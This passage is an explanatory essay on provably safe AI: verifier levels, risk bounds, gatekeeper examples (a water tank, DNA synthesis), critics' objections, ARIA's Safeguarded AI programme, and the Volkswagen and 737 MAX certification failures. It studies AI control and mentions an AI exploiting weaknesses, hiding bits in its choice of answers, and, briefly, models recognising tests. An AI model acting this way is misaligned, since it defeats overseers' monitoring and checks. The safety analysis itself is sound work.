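| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks representing some human concepts | Automated search for failures, from the outside |
| 5 | None needed: the specification holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
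| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what is still unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof that people can read |

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal calls for a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 10 is less important than it looks, because a small proof checker such as Lean's kernel can check a proof that nobody reads.

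A system can combine levels, for example by using a strict model of its own electronics and a looser one of the people around it. A higher level means a more ambitious model, not necessarily a more accurate one, so a level 4 model of the wrong pipe is worse than a level 3 model of the right one. Level 5 suits only properties that do not depend on the world, which is nearly true of the refund limit.

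### Probability bounds in place of absolute proofs

A guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. This also gives engineers a way to account for doubts about the world model. Suppose they prove that a plan is safe for n steps if the model is right, and believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the plan should then be safe with probability at least

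(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and the AI makes one decision a minute, the bound is 99.86 percent for a day but only 59 percent for a year. The true figure may be higher, because an error in the model does not always cause an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Shorter deployments make each proof easier, but they reduce the risk over a year only if the repeated checks catch errors in the model.

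The formula does not show where ε comes from. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, so its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 percent chance of doing the same. To be 95 percent confident, testers would need about three million failure-free miles. By the same arithmetic, it would take 5.7 years of error-free operation to show that ε is below one in a million per minute, and 5,700 years to show that it is below one in a billion. For very small risks, engineers therefore have to rely on physics or expert judgement for part of the estimate.

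Uncertainty about the world model can be much larger than the risk the proof allows. If a verifier proves that the risk is at most one in a billion when the model is right, and the model has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the upper bound on the total risk is still about 1 percent.

### Is provable safety the only route?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the stronger claim in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Omohundro restated the case in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). He argued that a powerful AI is likely to find and exploit every weakness in the systems around it, and that a complex system without a proof of safety very likely has weaknesses. He concluded that any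 method that works against such an AI must include proofs.

The proposal would extend these proofs to hardware. Simple sensors and chips would come with proofs based on physics, and each would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with the device. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems and prove that those are safe too.

The argument gives a good reason to want proofs, but it does not show that they are enough, because a powerful AI could attack the assumptions behind them. The memory attack Rowhammer works this way, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to start from physics. The argument also assumes that the AI looks for weaknesses. If researchers could reliably train an AI that had no goal of escaping, control would depend less on proofs.

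Both men also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which is more cautious. There may be other ways to get a quantitative guarantee, according to the paper. For example, researchers might extract a readable set of rules from a neural network and prove those rules safe. Dalrymple and colleagues think a world model will often be simpler than the extracted rules, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for winning.

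### A bounded task: filling a water tank

Suppose an AI controls the water flowing into a town's tank and tries to pump when electricity is cheap. The tank is 10 metres high and must not overflow. Every minute, the AI chooses an inflow that would raise the level by a metres, where a is between 0 and 0.5. Customers draw off enough water to lower it by d metres. If the level is h, a minute later it is

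h + a − d

The world model only limits d to between 0 and 0.4, and the proof covers every value in that range, so the model does not have to predict d. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, because an accurate model of people would be extremely hard to build. The model also includes the assumptions that the level sensor is accurate to within 0.1 metres and that the inlet valve closes when commanded.

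If the sensor reads m, the gatekeeper allows an inflow of a only if

m + 0.1 + a ≤ 10

The proof has two cases. If the gatekeeper allows the inflow, the true level is at most m + 0.1, so it cannot exceed 10 metres a minute later. If the gatekeeper rejects the inflow, a simple backup controller closes the valve and the level cannot rise. A tank that starts at or below 10 metres therefore never overflows, whatever the AI proposes.

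The gatekeeper only has to check that the backup controller can still keep the tank safe after the next step. Ammann describes this design, called black-box simplex, as a way to get lasting safety from proofs that cover only a short period. The design needs enough margin. If the valve took three minutes to close, the gatekeeper would have to leave room for up to 1.5 metres of extra water.

The theorem does not require the tank to contain any water, so the town needs a second specification for supply.

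An error in this world model often shows up in the readings. With the valve closed, sensor error alone can make the level appear to rise by at most 0.2 metres. If the reading rises by 0.3 metres, either the valve is leaking or water is entering some other way. A runtime monitor that compares readings with the model's predictions can raise an alarm, perhaps before the tank is full.

The monitor can also miss an error. Suppose the sensor sticks at 8 metres while the AI adds 0.3 metres a minute. The model predicts a steady reading if customers are drawing 0.3 metres a minute, so the monitor raises no alarm. If it is night and they are drawing nothing, the tank overflows in about seven minutes. A second sensor would help. If each sensor has a one in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The failures would not be independent if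 a frost could freeze both sensors.

### An open task: deciding which DNA is safe

DNA synthesis machines build DNA from a sequence of letters in a computer file. A machine that can make a gene for medical research might also make part of a dangerous virus. The debate about provable safety has produced three proposals for these machines, and each needs a different world model.

Omohundro's proposal is the simplest. A biosafety board lists the permitted DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper stops the synthesis machine from making anything else. The world model has to describe the machine and how someone might tamper with it, but not any biology. A laboratory could easily detect an error by reading the DNA the machine makes and comparing it with the list. The board takes on much of the difficulty, because it has to judge each new sequence and consider whether someone could join permitted pieces into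 something harmful. Researchers would have to wait for approval of new sequences.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious system, which would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. Its world model has to include the relationship between molecules and disease. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, argues that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body in molecular detail. Biologists are a long way from that. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois published a simulation of 20 minutes of one very simple bacterial cell's life, and a human body has tens of trillions of more complex cells.

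Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, replies that a safety check can address a narrower question. A virus has to get into human cells to infect anyone. The check would pair each protein the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus cannot infect people. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells, but it would not require simulating the body.

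This is a much smaller problem, though still beyond current methods, as Ammann acknowledges. Pairing a virus's 10 proteins with a few thousand human surface proteins would give tens of thousands of pairs to check. Modeling only proteins would also miss some threats. Influenza attaches to a sugar on the surface of cells, so it could pass a check based on a model that left out sugars. The narrower question also leaves out sequences that cause harm in other ways, for example by damaging crops.

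The DNA case differs most from the water tank in how people would discover a mistake. The tank's monitor receives a new reading every minute, but if a DNA model wrongly classifies a sequence as safe, the first sign might be an outbreak. Laboratories can test some of the model's predictions about how proteins bind, but they cannot test the whole model, because that would mean exposing people to possible viruses.

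### Can a proof be about the physical world?

Dickson's most general objection is that proofs are about symbols. Whatever researchers prove will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be imprecise and still be right. The statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A model built from true statements like this allows everything the real system can do, and some things it cannot. If everything the model allows is safe, the real system is safe too. The same reasoning underlies abstract interpretation of programs and the range for d in the water tank.

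This reply is logically sound, but someone still has to establish that the real system stays within the model. The model must also be tight enough to be useful, because nothing could be proved safe under a model that allowed for anything. Current practice is far from this standard, as one of Ammann's examples shows. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber on the bat. The imitation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the imitation's error.

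Dickson also argues that a proof about the world needs detailed data on its starting state. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need exact data. The water tank example supports this, because its proof works with a reading that is off by 0.1 metres. But the proof works because that error does not grow, whereas small errors multiply in a chaotic system. If an error of 0.1 doubled every hour, it would reach about 1.7 million after a day, and the proof would cover such a wide range of outcomes that it would rule out nothing.

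Ammann accepts this limit. The approach suits systems that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaos or by individual people's choices. Power grids and supply chains may qualify, but chatbots do not. Ammann and Dickson therefore agree on much of what cannot be modelled, but disagree about how much the systems that can be modelled matter. Dickson thinks the worst threats involve human bodies and minds, so proofs cannot rule them out. Ammann argues that verified software and safer infrastructure would give a dangerous AI, or a person using one, fewer targets.

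The third objection is that proofs about effects on the world have no precedent. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Dickson points out that they verified that the program would run as designed, but nobody proved that the craft would land. Ammann cites current or near-future uses of formal verification in passenger aviation, railways and self-driving vehicles. Some proofs, such as the closed-loop proofs for aircraft controllers, do include a model of physical motion, but they hold only if that model is accurate.

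Dickson is right that these are not unconditional guarantees about the world, but the framework's definition requires only a limit on risk relative to a stated model. The lack of precedents is better evidence against the DNA proposals, for which nobody has an adequate model, than against the water tank.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on random inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the framework has not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit". Its supporters now have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they studied the threats directly, by asking what could go wrong and why.

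Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can dispute them. In the water tank example, an engineer who knows that rain runs into the tank can point to the false assumption that the level cannot rise when the valve is closed. An informal study of threats might also have found the rain, but it would not have shown exactly which conclusions the rain affected.

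Writing down the assumptions does not make them true, however. A formal model is most useful when the assumptions are fairly certain but their consequences are hard to work out, as in a power grid with thousands of interacting parts. For DNA, the assumptions are the main uncertainty, so Hatfield-Dodds's complaint is much stronger. He describes the proposal to verify that DNA is safe as asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had only meant a list of approved sequences, which removes the objection by giving up the more ambitious claim.

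Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI able to take control from people would have to make complicated plans that worked reliably, and that if it can predict the world that well, an accurate world model must be possible. This does not quite follow, because the AI would only need to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might propose. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through billions of weights that nobody can read.

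In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds accused the framework's supporters of using two standards. He said they talk about closed, well-understood systems when discussing whether it is feasible, but about the need for guarantees on powerful general AI when discussing why it matters. He added that the two arguments often come from different people. The DNA debate shows the same shift, from judging any sequence to checking against a list.

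He also said that a runtime monitor would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. This is less convincing, because an engineer can be certain of a proof and still doubt one of its assumptions, which the monitor checks. But his point counts against the word "guaranteed", which suggests to most people that nothing further needs checking.

Omohundro and Hatfield-Dodds also disagree about whether people would accept the restrictions. Omohundro says that AI does not need goals of its own and can be limited to solving formally stated problems and proving its solutions correct. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such tools could compete with general AI. He also thinks the limit would not last, because a user could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out. Omohundro agrees that this is easy to do and concludes that infrastructure has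 to be secure against agents anyway.

A clever AI might also affect the world by manipulating the people who read its answers. If there are 1,000 equally good delivery schedules, the AI's choice among them can carry about 10 bits of hidden information, since 2^10 is 1,024. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This would work for some mathematical problems, but most useful work has many acceptable answers. A commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or what share of valuable work would remain if the AI never communicated freely. Those who replied suggested strict limits on how much people could read, but did not estimate that share.

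### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build the framework is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple led at first. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models and proofs, develop specialised AI systems that could use them, and run trials in industry. The programme's leaders hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

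In April 2025, nine teams received funding for the trials, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The plan then changed twice.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its work on the specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that ordinary AI companies would probably soon produce most of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

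It then cancelled the second phase of trials on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the trials were meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to giving people general access to powerful AI. This purpose rested on the assumption that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, which the page says turned out to be false. Nora Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became an adviser.

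*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also gives up the original hope of timely international agreement on gatekeepers, which it describes as less likely than before. It aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. The same tools might later help with energy, transport and medical devices.

ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's account of the funding call, the projects run in eight-week sprints. One earlier idea was a verified firewall for the internet connections between parts of a power grid. Its world model would have to describe a processor, a network and an attacker who can send any data. These are far easier to describe than the grid itself.

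The physical trial that ARIA describes in most detail concerns the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled mathematically how supplies move and identified promising uses for AI, which it is now working with companies to build and test. This groundwork is useful, but the team does not yet have an AI that runs part of a supply chain within a proved limit on risk. Hatfield-Dodds had called the framework "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. An early defender answered that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA's projects would serve as tests. By late 2026 the programme had cancelled the phase most likely to provide such a test for a physical system.

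ARIA said it made the change because AI was progressing quickly and cyberattacks were an urgent threat. It did not cite a failure to model the physical world. Dalrymple also said results come faster in information technology. The change is therefore not evidence that the critics were right, but it leaves their main objection untested.

Bengio has chosen a different way to build a world model. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor and restrain AI agents. Canada and Germany are backing LawZero with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, the approach learns many theories of the world from data and gives each a probability. Suppose theories with a combined probability of 99 percent predict no harm from an action, and the remaining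 1 percent predict harm half the time. The estimated risk is then 0.5 percent, and a system with a low risk limit could refuse the action. The method handles disagreement between theories well, but it can still rate a dangerous action as very safe if none of the theories includes the danger.

### Cheap proofs and the world model

When Ammann answered the critics in 2025, AI systems were only beginning to write useful proofs. By late 2026 they had written millions of lines of proof about Signal's code alone. This removes one obstacle to the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which had described the cost of expert labour as a very high burden even for simple software.

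It does not refute Dickson, who had accepted that AI would help with proofs. He argued that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification, and that AI good enough to solve those might arrive too late to help. The Signal proof is consistent with this view, since the team spent most of its effort on specifications, even though it only had to model a processor, an operating system and an idealised attacker.

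Faster proofs do make it easier to correct a world model. Suppose the town's engineers discover that rain can raise the water in the tank by 0.2 metres a minute, which no proof could have revealed. The old proof fails, because the tank can overflow even with the valve closed. An AI could propose an automatic drain and prove the new design safe, perhaps within hours, where specialists might once have needed weeks. It could also try hundreds of changes to the assumptions and report which assumptions the proof depends on, so that the engineers could spend their time measuring those.

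Ammann proposes AI assistants that help with modelling by suggesting parts of a model, searching the scientific literature and looking for surprising consequences that reveal a mistake. She does not want AI to do all of the modelling, because an error or a deliberate deception in the model would carry into every proof that used it. People therefore have to audit the model, and making proofs easier to produce does not make the audit easier. ARIA acknowledges this in its plan. Ammann writes that, as proofs multiply, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

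For climate, epidemics and ecosystems, she suggests that verification may have to aim for the more modest goal of consistency instead of correctness. A proof that an epidemic model is consistent would show that its parts do not contradict one another, but not that the disease will spread as the model predicts.

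## Volkswagen and the Boeing 737 MAX: how certification failed

To certify most of the machines that people trust with their lives, regulators use tests and documents that come largely from the manufacturer, without any proof of the machines' effects on the world. Every car on sale in the United States must have a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Airliners need a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Volkswagen obtained certificates for cars that cleaned their exhaust properly only during the official test. Boeing obtained one for the 737 MAX, whose software met its requirements but still helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people.

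### West Virginia University's road tests

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which harm the lungs and help form smog. A car can store NOx in a catalyst that the engine regularly clears, or break it down by spraying a urea solution into the exhaust. The official emissions test takes place in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds.

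The study that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt to show that diesels could be clean. According to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the work, the International Council on Clean Transportation wanted to test diesel cars sold in the United States, where limits were stricter, to convince European legislators that low NOx emissions were feasible. The project was awarded about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

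For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three cars on five Californian routes with instruments attached to the exhaust. The car with a NOx storage catalyst emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the federal standard allowed. One of the two cars with urea systems emitted 5 to 20 times as much, and the other met the standard except on a hilly route. When the two highest-emitting cars ran the official test cycle at a Californian laboratory, both met the standard comfortably.

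The researchers had checked the cars' computers for faults before the tests and found none. The road tests also started with warm engines, which normally emit less, so cold engines could not explain the gap. One of the two cars also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, averaging 0.26 grams of NOx per kilometre, six times the standard and about 16 times its own laboratory result. But it sometimes met the standard on flat stretches in cruise control, so its exhaust-cleaning equipment could evidently work.

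These measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two worst were Volkswagens. The company blamed technical problems and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but California's regulators kept testing and still found high emissions. The company admitted the cheating after regulators demanded an explanation, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. CAFEE dates the admission to 3 September 2015.

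The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September covering about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since 2008. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

### How the software recognised the test

According to the EPA's notice, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test the car runs on rollers, so it can reach motorway speeds without anyone turning the wheel. If the readings matched the test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. Otherwise it switched to a road setting that made them much less effective. Under the law, this software was a defeat device, which is prohibited.

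A laboratory result is evidence about the road only if the car behaves similarly in both places. Volkswagen's software recognised the test and made the car behave differently during it, so repeating the test would only have produced more passes. Some AI models also recognise tests. The binary-search bug, by contrast, did not depend on whether anyone was testing.

When a test is fixed and published, laboratories can repeat it, buyers can compare cars, and manufacturers know what they have to achieve. But a dishonest manufacturer also knows exactly which conditions to look for. Europe's test at the time, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), specified the car's speed for each of its 1,180 seconds. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) calls recognising such a test "a trivial software engineering task".

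Thompson and colleagues tested the cars on routes they chose and with their own instruments, so the software could not detect a standard test. They needed neither Volkswagen's code nor its cooperation. Europe has since added tests on public roads to its approval process. *RTLola on Board* (2021) presents a phone app that lets owners run a version of these tests using data from the car's diagnostic port. Its results are only indicative, because the data come from the manufacturer's own uncalibrated sensors.

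### A formal definition of cheating

Proving that a car is free of this kind of cheating, which computer scientists call software doping, requires a precise definition of it. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio, Finkbeiner and Hermanns, 2018) describes it informally, with examples such as a printer that rejects compatible cartridges from other brands. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) gives formal definitions. It describes doping as hidden functionality that deliberately favours someone against the interests of users or society, but its definitions concern only a program's behaviour, because intentions are hard to establish from a program.

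A clean program's outputs should change little when conditions depart slightly from the test. Let i be the inputs in the official test and i′ any other inputs. For a program P that always gives the same output for the same inputs, the requirement is

d_in(i, i′) ≤ κ_in ⟹ d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κ_out

Here d_in measures how far the conditions are from those of the official test, and d_out measures how much the outputs differ. The two limits, κ_in and κ_out, form a contract that a manufacturer could publish or a regulator could impose. The formula resembles local robustness for a neural network, except that it is centred on the official test.

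D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate the contract with a toy engine. If the throttle is at x and the controller injects a dose D of cleaning fluid, the engine emits x³/(2D). The official test covers throttle positions up to 1, but drivers can go up to 2. An honest controller always injects x², so emissions are x/2. A doped controller injects x² during the test but only x beyond it, where emissions are x²/2. Both engines emit 0.5 at a throttle of 1, but at 2 the honest engine emits 1 and the doped engine emits 2. With κ_in = 2 and κ_out = 1, the honest engine is clean because its emissions never differ from a test result by more than 1. The doped engine violates the contract because its emissions rise by 1.5 between throttle positions 1 and 2.

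This definition compares two runs of a program, so no single run can violate it. To prove that a program is clean, a verifier can join two copies of it into one larger program and prove a property of the pair. The proof requires the code, which carmakers treat as a trade secret, so most outsiders can only test the finished car. Moritz Contag and colleagues avoided this limit in 2017 by extracting the software from engine computers and analysing it. They searched about 900 versions and found potential defeat devices in about 400.

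### Doping tests on real cars

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried this on a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine. They allowed speeds to differ from the official cycle by up to 15 km/h at any moment, and NOx to differ by up to 180 mg/km. They then drove the cycle and two variants on rollers:

| Drive | Average speed | NOx | Within the contract? |
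|---|---|---|---|
| Official cycle | 33 km/h | 180 mg/km | Reference |
| The same with harder acceleration at four points | 29 km/h | 204 mg/km | Yes |
| The same with the speed rising and falling by up to 5 km/h about every 13 seconds | 34 km/h | 584 mg/km | No |

The small wave in the speed more than tripled NOx emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions fell slightly, so the engine was probably not burning more fuel. This is good evidence that the official result was a poor guide to emissions in similar driving, but it does not show that anyone cheated. The engine reduces NOx by feeding some exhaust back into its intake, and constant speed changes may disrupt this for ordinary technical reasons. The researchers' setup was also imperfect, as even their result for the official cycle did not match the car's data sheet.

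A failed test proves that the car violates the contract, provided the measurements are right, but a pass proves much less because the car could still fail on one of the many variants that nobody drove. Biewer and colleagues (2023) therefore automated the search for variants that would break the contract. They recorded six trips in two Audi A6s, used the recordings to predict NOx emissions from speed and acceleration, and ran a search algorithm on those predictions. For the older car, they predicted 86 mg/km on the official cycle and 182 mg/km on a variant, a difference of 96 where the contract allowed 88. For the newer car, 100 searches found nothing worse than 11 mg/km, compared with 9 mg/km on the official cycle. Nobody had yet driven the older car on the variant that the search found, so its violation is a prediction.

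The definition also leaves room for cheating, because it puts no limit on emissions once conditions differ too much from the test. In 2016 German authorities suspected that a Fiat model reduced its exhaust cleaning after 22 minutes. The NEDC test lasts just under 20 minutes, so a contract based on it would not have covered the reduction. A regulator can add reference cycles, but the choice of cycles and limits is itself a specification that can be wrong.

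### The 737 MAX and its faulty requirements

Unlike Volkswagen's software, which broke a reasonable rule, the 737 MAX's software followed a bad one. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. At a high angle of attack, when the wings met the air at a steep angle, the engines added lift and made the nose tend to rise. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer, countered this tendency by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

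Boeing designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only if both the angle of attack and the force of the manoeuvre were high, and it could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, dropped the condition on force and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS now relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. If the reading stayed high after the pilots had corrected the stabiliser, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

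Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report that a replacement sensor had read 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew tried to bring it back up. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after one sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the other read about 15. The Indonesian committee named nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including mistakes made outside Boeing such as the sensor's faulty calibration, poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency.

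Boeing's requirements depended on an assumption about pilots. The FAA's rules require failures with more serious consequences to be rarer. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category that allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure has to be rarer than one in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. When regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, airlines had 387 of them. If each flew eight hours a day, the "major" limit would allow about 11 failures a year across the fleet, and the "catastrophic" limit about one in 900 years.

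Boeing chose the milder category because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested this assumption by moving the stabiliser unexpectedly in a simulator, but had not simulated a failed sensor. A failed sensor also sets off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, so real pilots, most of whom had never heard of MCAS, had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms.

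The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that Boeing had evidence as early as 2012 against its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. MCAS tilted the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten.

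### Why a proof of the code would not have helped

In simplified form, MCAS was required to tilt the stabiliser whenever the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack was too high. On both flights that crashed, the measured angle was too high, and MCAS responded as required. The investigations did not trace the crashes to a coding error in MCAS.

If Boeing had proved that the code met this requirement for every possible sensor reading, the proof would have guaranteed that MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a false reading of 75 degrees. The requirement is flawed because it uses the "measured" angle as if it were the true angle. The theorems about ACAS Xu depend on sensors in the same way.

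The 2.5-degree limit had the same weakness as the shop's limit of $100 per refund. It applied to each activation of MCAS but not to the total, so repeated activations could each stay within the limit and together push the stabiliser to its stop.

Formal methods could have exposed these faults if someone had stated a different property, such as "no single sensor failure can make MCAS move the stabiliser by more than 2.5 degrees in total". A verifier that allowed one sensor to give any reading would soon have found a counterexample in which the reading stays high and MCAS acts repeatedly. But an engineer who thought to state that property would already have suspected the danger.

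Proving that pilots could always recover would have been harder, because the model would have needed to include their behaviour. If the model assumed that pilots respond within four seconds, a valid proof could have supported Boeing's conclusion. Writing down that assumption might have led someone to compare it with the ten-second result from 2012, but the proof would not have revealed that result.

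### Oversight by the manufacturer's own employees

The FAA relied on Boeing employees to do much of its certification work. This long-standing practice, called delegation, lets a manufacturer's engineers check designs and approve documents on the agency's behalf. The FAA delegates partly because it cannot employ specialists in every part of every aircraft. But these engineers owe a duty to the regulator while the manufacturer pays their salaries.

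According to the House committee, several of them knew about the ten-second test and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show that employees worried that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and training.

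The FAA group responsible for pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it believed the system acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Two Boeing pilots had learned that this was no longer true and misled the group about it, as Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, of fraud. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so its staff could not assess the system as a whole.

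Better-informed officials might have questioned the single sensor, though this is not certain. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that an unmodified MAX fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing prepared new software, and relied partly on reminding pilots of the emergency procedure. The Ethiopian crash came three months after that estimate.

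The committee was troubled that Boeing and the FAA continued to describe the certification as compliant with the rules. If they were right, compliance had not ensured safety even by the regulator's own standards. Weak oversight and faulty requirements need different remedies. An independent engineer with full access might have caught the fault in the requirement, but even a perfect requirement would not have stopped employees from withholding information about the next system.

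### The case for certification

Despite these failures, commercial aviation has a safety record that is hard to match in any other industry. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that, worldwide, about one passenger died for every 13.7 million who boarded a commercial flight from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. From 1968 to 1977 the figure was one in 350,000, so the risk fell by a factor of almost 40. Some of the improvement came from better engines, weather forecasts, pilot training and air traffic control. But certification also contributed by turning many of the lessons from accidents into rules for every later design, without proofs about most of the aircraft.

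Certification of aircraft software is also more demanding than the emissions test. DO-178C, the standard introduced earlier with ACAS Xu, grades software from A to E by the harm a failure could do. Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the author has to verify many of them. One objective is a strict form of test coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests would be enough for MCAS's three conditions. One confirms that MCAS activates when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the measured angle is high. Each of the others reverses one condition and confirms that MCAS stays inactive.

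All four tests would pass even if a sensor on the aircraft were broken, because DO-178C takes the software's requirements from an earlier stage of the design. The hazard category, which influences the software's level, comes from the same stage, so a mistake there can lead to both a wrong requirement and less rigorous checks of the code.

Within these limits, regulators already accept proofs in place of some tests and reviews, under the supplement DO-333. The developer must show that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold, and must still run tests on the actual hardware. Airbus was using proofs before DO-333 appeared in 2011. In 2003 Astrée, a tool based on abstract interpretation, proved that an Airbus A340 flight-control program of 132,000 lines had no run-time errors such as overflows. For the A380, Airbus replaced some tests of individual program units with proofs.

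### Investigation and liability

An accident investigation starts from what happened, so it can find faults that no one specified in advance. Investigators recovered flight data showing that the two sensors disagreed, traced the Lion Air sensor to a repair shop in Florida, and compared Boeing's assumptions with what the crews did. The House committee obtained internal emails and test results. Formal verification would not have covered any of this evidence, because it checks only the model it is given.

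The NTSB's independence matters here, as independence did for the emissions measurements. Because it does not certify aircraft, it can criticise the FAA without condemning its own decisions. It recommends ways to prevent accidents and cannot impose penalties. The investigations led to a redesign before the MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Congress also tightened the rules on delegation and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

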